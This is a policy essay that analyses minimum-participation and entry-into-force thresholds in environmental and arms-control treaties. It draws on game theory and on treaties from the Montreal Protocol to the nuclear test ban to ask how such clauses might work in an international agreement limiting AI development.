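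Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why states with a reason to free ride would agree to a minimum-participation clause. In their game, countries first choose the minimum by unanimous vote, then decide whether to join, and then set their policies. They find that a treaty with a binding minimum can form with fewer than all countries as members. This explains why all countries often agree on a minimum even though some don't intend to sign. In the example, two states that stay outside an eight-member treaty get 8 each, twice what they would get outside the self-enforcing treaty of four, so they have good reason to vote for the clause.

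With a minimum of eight, every state would prefer to be one of the two outsiders, so each may delay ratifying and hope that eight others join. A minimum of ten removes this incentive because the treaty takes effect only if all ten states ratify. A state that ratifies gains 6.5 if all the others do too and loses nothing if any other state refuses, so ratifying never leaves it worse off than refusing. Ten identical states should therefore choose a minimum of ten, which would raise their total gain from 52 to 65.

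The case for a minimum of ten depends on the states being identical. The minimum works well if they all want the treaty but don't trust each other. However, a state that expects AI to benefit it more than harm it may well veto the treaty by refusing to join.

The clause also spares members the burdens of the treaty until enough of them have joined. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (2020) analyses the case where participants bear a burden even if too few others take part. If everyone is needed, the game is a stag hunt. If only some are needed and the burden is large, it is a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody takes part. If only some are needed and the burden is small, either nobody or only some of the players take part. Governments that halted their AI projects while waiting for rivals to ratify would face this harder problem.

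*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni 2021) applies a game of this harder kind to ethical rules for AI research. In its simulations, a hundred people work in groups of up to twenty and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Those who follow the rules give up some benefit, and if too few people in a group do so, everyone in it risks a loss. Cooperation is most likely when groups are small, the sacrifice is minor and people think failure would be dangerous. This favours starting with few members, but the model is about voluntary norms among researchers, who cannot make a conditional and binding agreement as states can in a treaty.

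### Broad but shallow, or narrow but deep

Negotiators can also make joining more attractive by asking for less, because a member gains less by leaving a shallower treaty. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002) compares the usual "narrow but deep" agreement with a "broad but shallow" one, which every country joins and whose obligations are as strong as they can be while still keeping everyone in. It finds that countries will often do better with the broad but shallow kind. This result requires a somewhat weaker concept of rationality than usual, which affects whether the threats behind such a treaty are believable.

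In Finus's climate model, members can each propose an equal percentage cut for everyone and adopt the lowest proposal. If all twelve regions joined, a treaty with this rule would give up almost half of the welfare that an efficient treaty would produce. But no efficient treaty is stable without payments, whereas a lowest-proposal treaty between the European Union, China, India and the rest-of-the-world group is stable and raises global welfare to $2,725 billion. If members can trade their quotas, a larger treaty that includes the United States, Japan, the European Union, China and India gives no member a reason to leave. Welfare then reaches $3,350 billion, about a third of the way from no cooperation to full cooperation.

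This argument is weaker for the most dangerous AI systems. Modest emission cuts still do some good, but a cap on AI training may do almost no good if it is set above the level at which systems become dangerous, however many states accept it. If states don't know where that level is, even a loose cap lowers the chance of crossing it, but no one can say by how much.

Other shallow obligations could be more useful. Agreeing only to report large training runs or to let inspectors into data centres would do little by itself to improve safety. But states would learn whether their rivals are building advanced AI, which is what each of them most needs to know in a stag hunt.

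### Paying the reluctant state

In a weakest-link problem free riding takes a different form, because an outsider can't enjoy other states' restraint without holding back as well.

Caparrós and Finus find that identical states facing such a problem don't need a treaty, because each wants the same level of restraint and will match the others. But their model assumes that the states settle on the best of many possible equilibria, and any lower level that they all matched would also be an equilibrium. A later paper, *The Corona-Pandemic* (2020), reports an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. Players could form a team, but only if everyone who had asked to join confirmed. Each member then proposed a level, and the lowest proposal applied to the whole team. The option to form a team could change the outcome substantially even when all the players were identical. The team's rules resemble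 a treaty that requires every listed state to ratify, and they seem to help in the same way, by reducing the risk of being the only one to make an effort.

States that value safety differently need a treaty with payments. Suppose x units of restraint cost a state x²/2, and every state's safety equals the smallest x that any of them chooses. State A values each unit of safety at 2, while B and C value it at 6. A would choose 2 units on its own. B and C would prefer 6, but restraint beyond A's level adds no safety, so all three stop at 2. A's payoff is then 2, and B and C get 10 each.

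A treaty between A and B that maximised their combined payoff would set restraint at 4 units. B would get 16, but A would get 0 and would leave. If B pays A anything between 2 and 6, both are better off in the treaty than out of it. C, a non-member, also raises its restraint to 4 because the extra safety now outweighs the burden, and it gets 16 without paying A anything.

C still free rides, but on B's payment instead of B's restraint. This can stop the treaty from growing. If all three states joined, the best level would be 4⅔ units and their combined payoff would be 32.7. But B and C would each get 16 by staying out and letting the other pay, and A would get 2 by leaving. These outside payoffs add up to 34, so no division of the 32.7 can keep all three in.

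A clause that requires all three to ratify solves this problem. If any of them refuses, restraint falls back to 2 units and the combined payoff to 22, so full participation now leaves plenty to share. The clause helps even though the keen states did not want to build more than A did, because it stops each keen state from leaving the other to pay. Caparrós and Finus show that even without such a clause, suitable payments can always sustain some treaty that improves on no cooperation.

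Supporters of an AI treaty would have to decide what to offer a reluctant state in return for joining. Cash is unlikely to persuade a rich frontier state, so they might have to offer access to chips, a share in the commercial gains, or a concession on an unrelated dispute. The state would also have an incentive to exaggerate its reluctance.

### What players do in the laboratory

In one set of experiments on minimum participation, players first voted on how many members an agreement would need to take effect, then decided in turn whether to join, knowing what earlier players had chosen. The clause was highly effective when the best outcome for the group required everybody to join, but much less so when it required only some of them, such as three. Players often deliberately blocked agreements even though they would have made money by joining.

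A dislike of unfairness can explain those refusals, while pure self-interest can't. A player may choose to earn nothing rather than do the work while others get the same benefit for free. Governments have to defend their treaties to voters who may feel the same way. A clause that openly leaves room for free riders, such as one requiring only eight of ten states to join, could therefore fail even when every state would gain from it. A clause that names all the frontier states is less likely to fail this way, since few people would think it unfair that a country with no advanced AI industry hadn't ratified.

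Other experiments study thresholds set by nature rather than by a treaty. Each player receives a fund and decides how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. If total spending falls short, the whole group loses heavily. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) summarises the findings. Groups can coordinate well enough to avoid catastrophe when they know how much spending is needed, but if they don't know, coordination collapses and catastrophe is "all but guaranteed". Even so, players cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

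According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, Barrett and Dannenberg explained the collapse in 2012 by showing that uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each of ten players 5 and that a unit of prevention costs 1. If everyone knows the threshold and the group is one unit short, the player who supplies the last unit pays 1 to save itself 5. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten levels, an extra unit reduces the chance of catastrophe by only ten percentage points, which is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the player who pays 1 for it.

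AI resembles the case where the danger threshold is uncertain. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, and researchers disagree widely about where to set limits on training. A minimum-participation clause removes part of this uncertainty by specifying how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. A government can then know when its ratification is the last one needed. But it still can't know whether the treaty's limits are strict enough, so it may push for weaker ones.

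These players risked small sums over an hour or two, and most experiments of this kind give everyone the same stakes. Such experiments are better evidence about which features make cooperation easier than about how likely governments are to succeed.

### Would states really give up after a near miss?

The clause works only if states believe that falling short would leave them with no treaty. In the earlier example of ten states and a minimum of eight, imagine that seven have ratified and the eighth announces that it will not. The seven are supposed to go back to building and get 0 each. But they could write a new treaty with a minimum of seven and get 3.5 each, or apply the old one provisionally, as governments did with the cocoa agreement.

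If the eighth state expects this, it refuses and gets 7. The seventh can then refuse for the same reason, since it would get 6 outside a treaty of six but only 3.5 inside a treaty of seven. States keep dropping out until four members are left, because the remaining three really would give up if one of the four refused. If states can renegotiate freely, the clause gets them only the small self-enforcing treaty they could have had without it.

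This objection is serious for additive risks but weaker for non-additive ones, where the members may have little reason to go ahead without the missing state. In Conitzer's stag hunt, if B refuses to join and builds, A gets −0.5 by building and −1.5 by holding back, so A really would abandon the treaty. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, each firm can likewise deter the other from a breach by threatening to race in response. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

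Whether the threat to start building again is believable therefore depends on which state stays out. If it is the most advanced state, the others might gain so little from their restraint that everyone expects them to abandon it. If it is a state that poses 1% of the danger, that state knows the others would be foolish to start building again. Making its ratification compulsory would let it demand favours without reducing the danger much.

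Those demands could be large. In the ten-state example, seven states that believe the eighth can wreck the treaty would together offer up to 31.5 for its signature, their entire gain from the treaty. If they are willing to go ahead without the eighth state, its signature is worth only 7 to them. A believable threat to abandon the treaty if it falls just short of the minimum participation therefore makes free riding harder, but it also lets a holdout demand more for signing.

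Fear of AI can also weaken the threat to resume. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states will race against a racing rival only if losing control is less than about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. A government that thinks losing control is worse than that will hold back whatever happens, so it can't make the threat convincingly. The same problem appears in Conitzer's game when governments disagree about r. Suppose a second project does half as much extra damage as the first, and A puts r at 3 while B puts it at 3/4. A will then hold back and B will build, whatever the other does. A minimum-participation clause won't change B's decision, because B knows that A will hold back anyway.

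Real governments may still find it harder to go ahead than these calculations suggest, because a new treaty requires new negotiations and another round of approval at home. Politicians can also limit their own options. Finus notes that in 1997 the US Senate voted unanimously to make meaningful participation by developing countries a condition for ratifying a climate treaty. The missing countries may not have been the senators' real reason, but the vote made it harder for the government to join without them. Laboratory players also turned down profitable agreements, which suggests that resentment of free riders can make a threat to refuse credible.

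None of this would reassure a government whose security depended on the members' threat not to be bound unless every required state joined. The most dependable clause would list only the states without which the others would prefer not to be bound. For AI, these are probably the one or two leading states and any close rival that could overtake them during a pause. A clause that required more states would depend on the members carrying out the threat when doing so would hurt them and going ahead without the last state looked most sensible.

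## What have participation thresholds done in environmental treaties?

Governments have put minimum-participation clauses into environmental treaties for decades, so the theory can be compared with what happened. Four of the five treaties below require both a minimum number of ratifications and a weighted threshold.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Weighted condition | Time from adoption to meeting the condition |
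|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer), 1987 | 11 | Two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the chemicals | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate), 1997 | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | 6 years 11 months |
| Ballast Water Management Convention (shipping), 2004 | 30 | 35% of the world's merchant shipping tonnage | 12 years 7 months |
| Paris Agreement (climate), 2015 | 55 | 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 10 months |
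| High Seas Treaty (marine life), 2023 | 60 | None | 2 years 3 months |

How long a treaty took to enter into force depended more on whether the large contributors wanted it than on the percentage it required. The shipping convention required the lowest percentage and took the longest, while the ozone treaty required the highest and met it in little more than a year.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and aerosols. Under its entry clause, *Article 16* (UN Environment Programme), the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional bodies had ratified it by then and together accounted for "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption" of the chemicals. Otherwise, it would take effect ninety days after the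 conditions were met.

If a clause requires a share q of something, any state with more than 1 − q can block the treaty alone. Governments were still arguing about q a week before the ozone treaty was signed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, the draft let countries veto the treaty only if they together made 40% of the world's CFCs. The United States then proposed giving a veto to any country that made 10%, including Japan and the Soviet Union. It didn't want American companies to face limits that their foreign competitors escaped, and one US official thought the veto would be mostly symbolic because every major country would join anyway. The Soviet Union supported the proposal. Canada, France and several others opposed it, and the head of New Zealand's delegation compared it to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of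 your catch".

The final figure of two-thirds was much closer to the draft than to the American proposal. By the end of 1988, 29 countries and the European Economic Community had ratified. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) put their share of consumption at 83%. The treaty took effect on the first possible day.

On paper, the treaty could not take effect without the United States, because American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs and the members had only 16 percentage points to spare above the threshold. But the United States had no reason to demand concessions in return for ratifying, because it had wanted a stricter treaty. It had asked for a 95% cut by the end of the century, and the treaty required about half. The main concessions went to other countries, before any country had ratified. The Los Angeles Times' *46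 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that developing countries got a ten-year exemption and that the Soviet Union could finish the CFC plants it was building.

A weighted threshold also requires someone to determine each country's weight. Only 70 countries and the European Economic Community had reported their consumption by the end of 1988, so UNEP estimated the rest. It sent its estimates to the governments that had not reported and treated the figures as correct unless a government objected by a deadline.

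Governments may also try to influence the figures. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) presents evidence that producers raised their output before the negotiations to get a more generous baseline. That baseline determined how much members had to cut rather than when the treaty began, but states could inflate the figures used for a participation threshold in the same way.

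### What brought everyone else into the ozone treaty?

The Montreal Protocol had 163 parties by 1997 and included every state by 2009. Dugoua (2021) reports that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. Trade restrictions, cheap substitutes and payments may each have contributed.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members and threatened to ban trade with them in products made with those chemicals. A country that imported its CFCs risked losing its supply if it stayed out. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that exporters also had a reason to recruit their customers. The treaty limited each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so every tonne they sold to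 a non-member counted against their own limit.

Brack, who wrote a book on these rules, concluded that they did a lot to attract signatories. Other treaties offer some support. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, which covers 647 agreements, finds that those restricting economic activity tend to have more amendments. It suggests that such rules can lead businesses in non-member countries to press their governments to join. But the link with amendments is a correlation, and governments may put tough trade rules mainly into treaties they already intend to strengthen.

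CFC substitutes better explain why the big producers agreed. CFC makers had long said that no affordable alternative existed. In October 1986, eleven months before the signing, DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that with the right incentives it could sell substitutes in volume within five years. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that some of the main CFC producers were also the main inventors of the replacements. These companies expected strict rules at home and preferred rules that also bound their competitors. A worldwide limit would also create foreign demand for their new products.

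Despite the trade rules and the substitutes for CFCs, China and India would not join without financial and technical help. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund for developing countries, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade restrictions had been in the treaty since 1987, so the timing suggests that the two countries joined because of the fund. Both had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so a trade ban threatened them less than it would a small importer.

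The three causes operated together, so the evidence can't cleanly separate their effects. The most plausible account is that substitutes brought in the rich producers, trade rules made staying out unattractive for countries that depended on those producers, and payments persuaded the large developing countries to join. The entry threshold had little to do with the growth in membership after 1989, because members had already met it.

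The treaty also became much stricter after it took effect. Members can bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds everyone six months later without a new round of ratifications. They used such votes to turn the original 50% cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out for developed countries by 1996. Adding new chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification lagged. In September 1999 the treaty had 170 members, but only 99 had accepted the 1992 amendment and 24 the 1997 one.

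### Kyoto and the price of Russia's signature

The Kyoto Protocol limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. It would take effect ninety days after two conditions were met. At least 55 parties had to ratify, and they had to include industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Iceland's ratification met the first condition in May 2002, according to McLean and Stone's *The Kyoto Protocol*. The second condition was met about two and a half years later.

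The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after ratification by countries that had produced at least 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 emissions. At first no single country could block it, because even the largest emitter, the United States, had only about 36%. The United States rejected the treaty in March 2001, which left about 64%, so any country or bloc with more than 9% could now block it. Only the European Union, which wanted the treaty, and Russia, with 17.4%, were large enough. Japan, with 8.5%, fell just short. When Australia, with about 2%, also refused in June 2002, Japan would have gained a veto if it hadn't just ratified.

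A state can therefore block a weighted threshold if

its share > (1 − q) − the combined share of the states that have already refused

Each time a state refuses to join, the remaining large states become more powerful. Negotiators who look only at each state's share on signing day can fail to foresee which state will end up pivotal.

Russia had already secured a generous target in 1997. It could emit as much as in 1990, although its industry had collapsed and its emissions had fallen by more than a quarter, so it had surplus allowances to sell to other countries. At a conference in Marrakesh in 2001, after the United States had refused to join, Russia asked for more credit for the carbon its forests absorb. The draft decision, UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), raised the limit on this credit to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, nearly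 double the earlier figure, and a footnote describes the change as correcting an error.

Russia still didn't ratify. It wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the European Union had insisted that it first raise its domestic gas prices to world levels. In May 2004 the EU dropped that demand and backed Russia's application. DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004) quotes President Putin as saying that day, "The EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO". Putin promised to speed up ratification, and Russia ratified in November. The protocol took effect in February 2005 with 128 parties.

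Some of the delay had other causes. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, describe opposition from a leading climate scientist and from Putin's chief economic adviser, who thought the limits would hold back growth. Putin denied that there was a formal bargain, but Henry and Sundstrom conclude that benefits in other policy areas and Russia's image abroad explain both the delay and the decision to ratify. The treaty had become less valuable to Russia because the American refusal removed the largest likely buyer of its allowances. Estimates of Russia's potential income from these sales fell from $4–35 billion a year in 2001 to $150 million–$2 billion in 2004. The American exit gave Russia more bargaining power and a stronger reason to seek other benefits in return for ratifying.

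The EU made concessions to Russia so that the treaty could start. Russia's membership itself required few emissions cuts, if any, because its limit was far above its emissions. Without the 55% rule, the EU and Japan could have started in 2002 and left Russia's membership optional. The EU gave up higher Russian gas prices to get Russia to join, although McLean and Stone note that raising those prices to world levels would have cut emissions much more than joining Kyoto did.

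Russia had power more because the treaty couldn't take effect without it than because of reluctance at home. Putin's party controlled parliament, which approved the treaty by 334 votes to 73 once Putin supported it. Poland's parliament was far more independent, but the treaty never depended on Poland. Poland ratified in 2002 because it wanted to join the EU, and the European Commission later made it cut its planned allowances by 16.5%. Across all the countries that McLean and Stone studied, governments didn't get better emissions targets because they had difficulty ratifying at home. They regard Russia as a rare case of a government clearly using ratification as a bargaining chip.

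Concessions to Russia and other countries raised the treaty's average target from 96.6% of 1990 emissions in 1997 to an effective 101% after Marrakesh. An agreement to cut emissions had become one that allowed them to rise slightly. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls the limits too generous but adds that tighter ones wouldn't have been enough without some way to enforce participation and compliance. Trade restrictions like Montreal's are one option, although Barrett doubts that strong ones would be credible for climate change. Fossil fuels go into almost everything that countries trade, so a ban would hurt members far more than Montreal's ban on one family of chemicals did.

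### How Paris started so quickly

The Paris Agreement kept Kyoto's number 55 but also counted developing countries' emissions. To take effect, it needed at least 55 parties with at least an estimated 55% of total global emissions, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016), the formal notice that the treaty would enter into force. This gave weight to China and India, whose emissions had not counted under Kyoto's formula.

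The Paris Agreement's threshold was met on 5 October 2016, when the European Union and several of its members joined. This brought the total to 74 parties with 58.82% of emissions, according to WRI's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle to Begin New Era*. China and the United States, with about 20% and 18% of emissions, had joined a month earlier. If both had refused, the other countries, with the remaining 62%, could still have met the threshold, but Russia would again have had to join.

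Countries joined the Paris Agreement quickly mainly because it required so little of them. Each country chooses its own target and must take steps towards it, but has no legal duty to meet it. Because governments could set their own terms, they had little to gain from holding out for better ones. President Obama could also join without the approval of the Senate, which had been the obstacle to US ratification of the Kyoto Protocol.

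In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett contrasts the Paris Agreement with the Montreal Protocol, which set firm limits and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Paris is close to the "broad but shallow" treaties described in Barrett's earlier work. Its quick entry into force is good evidence that governments will ratify a weak agreement, but it doesn't show that a 55% threshold would work as smoothly for a demanding one.

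### Counting ships and counting states

The Ballast Water Management Convention requires ships to treat or exchange the seawater they carry as ballast, which can spread species from one port to another. Governments adopted it in 2004 and set it to enter into force a year after ratification by at least 30 states whose merchant fleets made up at least 35% of the world's tonnage. Finland's ratification met the condition in September 2016. By then 52 states had joined, so for years the tonnage threshold had been the only unmet requirement.

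The convention counts ships toward the country where they are registered, and many owners register their ships in countries they have little other connection to. Panama had around 18% of the world's tonnage, so it could have brought the treaty into force years earlier. It joined a month after Finland, when the threshold had already been met. An AI threshold based on computing power would raise a similar question about which country to count, because a data centre may be in a different country from the company that runs it.

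The members' share of world tonnage also kept changing, because owners build, scrap and re-register ships all the time, whereas Montreal and Kyoto used fixed base years. In late 2015 the share was so close to 35% that the International Maritime Organization, which administers the convention, had to recheck the world's tonnage before it could say whether the members had reached the threshold.

Finland's ratification met the threshold, but Finland got no special reward like Russia's. Its fleet was small, and many other states could have supplied the missing fraction. Meeting the threshold gives a state bargaining power only if the treaty can't take effect without that state.

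The High Seas Treaty needed ratification by any sixty states to enter into force. AZERTAC's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold, to enter into force* reports that Morocco became the sixtieth party and Sierra Leone the sixty-first on the same day in September 2025. If Morocco had asked for a concession, the others could have waited for Sierra Leone. A threshold that only counts ratifications gives almost no state a veto, but it also allowed the treaty to take effect without the United States.

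A weighted threshold gives large contributors bargaining power, but how much they use it depends on what they want. The United States could have blocked the Montreal Protocol but pushed for deeper cuts instead. Russia cared much less about Kyoto than about trade, and the EU's climate policy depended on the treaty, so Russia could demand large concessions.

### When a member leaves

The Paris Agreement stayed in force both times the United States withdrew, because its 55% threshold applies only to entry into force. The first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020. The country rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026.

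By then the other members' emissions were well above 55% of the world total, but this made no legal difference. If the United States had been able to leave on the day the threshold was met, the remaining parties would have accounted for about 41% of emissions and would still have been bound. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto in 2012 likewise released no other party from its obligations.

The Paris Agreement's withdrawal clause slowed the first American exit. A party had to wait three years before giving notice to leave, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The agreement entered into force four days before the 2016 US election, so President Trump couldn't complete a withdrawal until November 2020. The participation threshold helped only by letting the three-year wait start early. The second US withdrawal came after that wait had ended, so it took only one year.

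The other parties could tolerate this because their own targets didn't depend on American membership, and their emission cuts still did some good.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The OECD notes that ozone-depleting chemicals, like carbon dioxide, do the same damage wherever they are released. The Montreal Protocol could therefore deal with most of the problem when it began, because its members accounted for 83% of consumption. An AI treaty whose members had 83% of the world's computing power might remove very little risk if the most advanced developer were outside it.

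Concessions would also be harder to limit in an AI treaty. Russia's extra forest credits weakened Kyoto by a known number of tonnes, and the rest of the agreement kept its value. If a pivotal state demanded permission to finish one very large training run as a condition of joining, that exemption could preserve most of the danger the treaty was meant to remove. The parties would do better to offer something unrelated to the danger, such as the trade concession Russia received.

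Of these harms, the damage from ballast water depends least on the total amount discharged, since a single discharge can bring in a species that then spreads by itself. The convention could still take effect with 35% of shipping tonnage because members must apply its rules to any ship that enters their ports, including ships from non-member states. This gives members leverage over foreign ships, which have to call at those ports to do business there. A developer can train a dangerous AI system without entering a member's territory, so members of an AI treaty would need some other way to reach it, such as control over the supply of chips.

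Old data are also a bigger problem for AI than for emissions. Kyoto's formula gave Russia 17.4% of the weight in 2004 because it counted what Soviet factories had emitted in 1990. Putin's economic adviser put Russia's share of world emissions at about 6% by then. Computing power can shift between countries much faster than emissions do, so after a seven-year wait the clause might let a state that no longer mattered block the treaty while giving a new leader no weight.

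A threshold like the one the United States proposed in 1987 might be more reasonable for AI than it was for CFCs. Most governments rejected the 90% threshold for CFCs because they feared a veto more than they feared an outsider with a tenth of production. If one outsider could sustain the danger from AI by itself, a leading state would have much stronger grounds for insisting that its closest rivals be bound before it was.

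## What have participation thresholds done in arms control treaties?

Arms control resembles AI more than pollution control does in one respect. A state that gives up a weapon while its rival keeps one may be less safe than if both had kept theirs. Negotiators have tried very different clauses to deal with this risk.

| Treaty | What it needed to start | When it started | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
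| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | All five signatories | After 18 months | Japan's notice ended it for everyone in 1936 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Three named powers | After two months | 125 parties, but never France or China |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco (nuclear-free Latin America), 1967 | Every eligible state, though each could waive this for itself | 1968 for the first members, 2002 for all | All 33 states of the region joined |
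| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three named powers and 40 other states | After 20 months | 191 parties, without India, Israel or Pakistan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | After 4 years 3 months | 193 parties |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | 179 ratifications, with nine of the 44 missing |

### How 44 states got a veto over the test ban

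The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only once all 44 listed states have ratified it. Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, gives two reasons for the list. No state wanted to give up testing while an adversary remained free to test. Many delegations also saw little point in a ban that left out the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) or the three nuclear-threshold states of the time (India, Pakistan and Israel).

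The negotiators didn't name only those eight because India didn't want the treaty to mark it out as a problem, and other governments didn't want to reward states with a special status for having built bombs. Instead, the drafters used existing lists. They selected members of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked body that negotiated the treaty, that had taken part in its 1996 session and had a nuclear power or research reactor according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This neutral test included the eight states that mattered most and 36 others, including Peru, Bangladesh and Zaire.

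The test ban negotiators also saw that the Chemical Weapons Convention might take effect without the United States or Russia, which had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons. It was close to the 65 ratifications it needed, and neither country had ratified. China, Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt were among the states that insisted on a demanding list of countries that had to ratify the test ban before it took effect. The United States suggested requiring only 95% of the listed states, but gave way because it feared there would otherwise be no treaty. Most negotiators expected the list to delay the treaty by a few years at most.

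Of the five states that insisted, only Britain now counts towards the 44. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, saying that it was matching the United States. *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, lists the nine states still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it isn't one of the 44, so the treaty came no closer to taking effect.

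The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) by 51 votes to 48 in 1999; approval needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that other states could cheat undetected and that the United States couldn't maintain its own weapons without testing. Several other holdouts were waiting for each other. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) predicted that China would very probably ratify after the United States did. Pakistan had said it would sign once India had, and Egypt and Israel linked their decisions to peace in the Middle East.

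### Would a different clause have saved it?

Koplow cites commentators who call the clause "the worst entry-into-force provision ever negotiated". It is certainly a bad one, but a shorter list would not have brought the treaty into force either. The nine missing states include six of the eight that the negotiators most wanted. A list of the five recognised nuclear powers would also have failed, since the United States and China have never ratified. Even the American proposal of 95% would have required 42 of the 44 ratifications, and only 35 are in place.

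If any 65 ratifications had been enough, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have entered into force long ago. But it would mostly have bound states that had already promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to have nuclear weapons. By Koplow's count, the states whose ratifications are now missing carried out almost nine-tenths of the world's nuclear tests, so in this case the holdouts do account for most of the remaining danger.

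The same states might not have ratified under an easier clause. Russia could safely ratify in 2000 because its ratification wouldn't bind it until the United States and China were bound too. If ratifying had immediately ended its right to test, Russia might well have waited.

The length of the list also made it harder to win over the holdouts. Russia could trade its ratification of the Kyoto Protocol for concessions because it was the last large state that the treaty needed. None of the test ban's holdouts is in that position. A concession to Egypt would achieve very little while eight others stayed out, so nobody has much reason to offer one. The holdouts can also avoid blame because there are so many of them. India pledged to the UN in about 1999 that it wouldn't be one of a handful of states blocking the treaty, but that pledge puts little pressure on it while so many others are blocking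 the treaty too.

The clause is also very hard to fix. States can't use the treaty's amendment procedure until the treaty is in force. States that have ratified hold regular conferences to speed up entry into force, but FAS's *Article XIV* explains that these conferences have no authority to waive the requirement. Supporters did get round one veto in 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) reports that when the Conference on Disarmament couldn't reach the consensus it needed, the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote. But the General Assembly couldn't ratify the treaty on behalf of any state.

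### What the test ban achieves anyway

The signatories began building the treaty's monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The network detects tremors in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and it samples the air for radioactive particles. By September 2025, 307 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories were certified, and the network had detected North Korea's nuclear tests. In 2017, Koplow reported that China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan had been slow to set up stations or unwilling to send data from them.

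North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a nuclear explosion this century, but much of this restraint began before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and France and China finished a few months before the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, after it had opened, and then stopped without signing it. The treaty probably helped turn these separate decisions into a general expectation that nobody would start testing again, though it is hard to know how much it added.

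States that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have a duty not to defeat its purpose before it enters into force. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly accepted that a test explosion would do so. Some lawyers argue that the long wait for entry into force has already undermined that duty.

The test ban treaty's monitoring is weakest for very small explosions. The United States accuses China of conducting a low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the monitoring data on that event inconclusive and notes that short-notice inspections, which might settle the question, can't happen until the treaty is in force. An easier entry-into-force clause would not by itself have sent inspectors to Lop Nur, because China would still have had to join.

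President Trump has responded to these suspicions by threatening to test "on an equal basis". Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia has also threatened to resume testing, and that both Russia and China deny having already done so. The moratorium closely resembles the stag hunt between two AI developers. Each power may be content not to test as long as the others don't, but a suspicion that nobody can check may be enough to end the moratorium.

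### Naming the states that are ready

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also gave named states a veto, but only three: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They had negotiated the treaty and wanted it, so it took effect in two months. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

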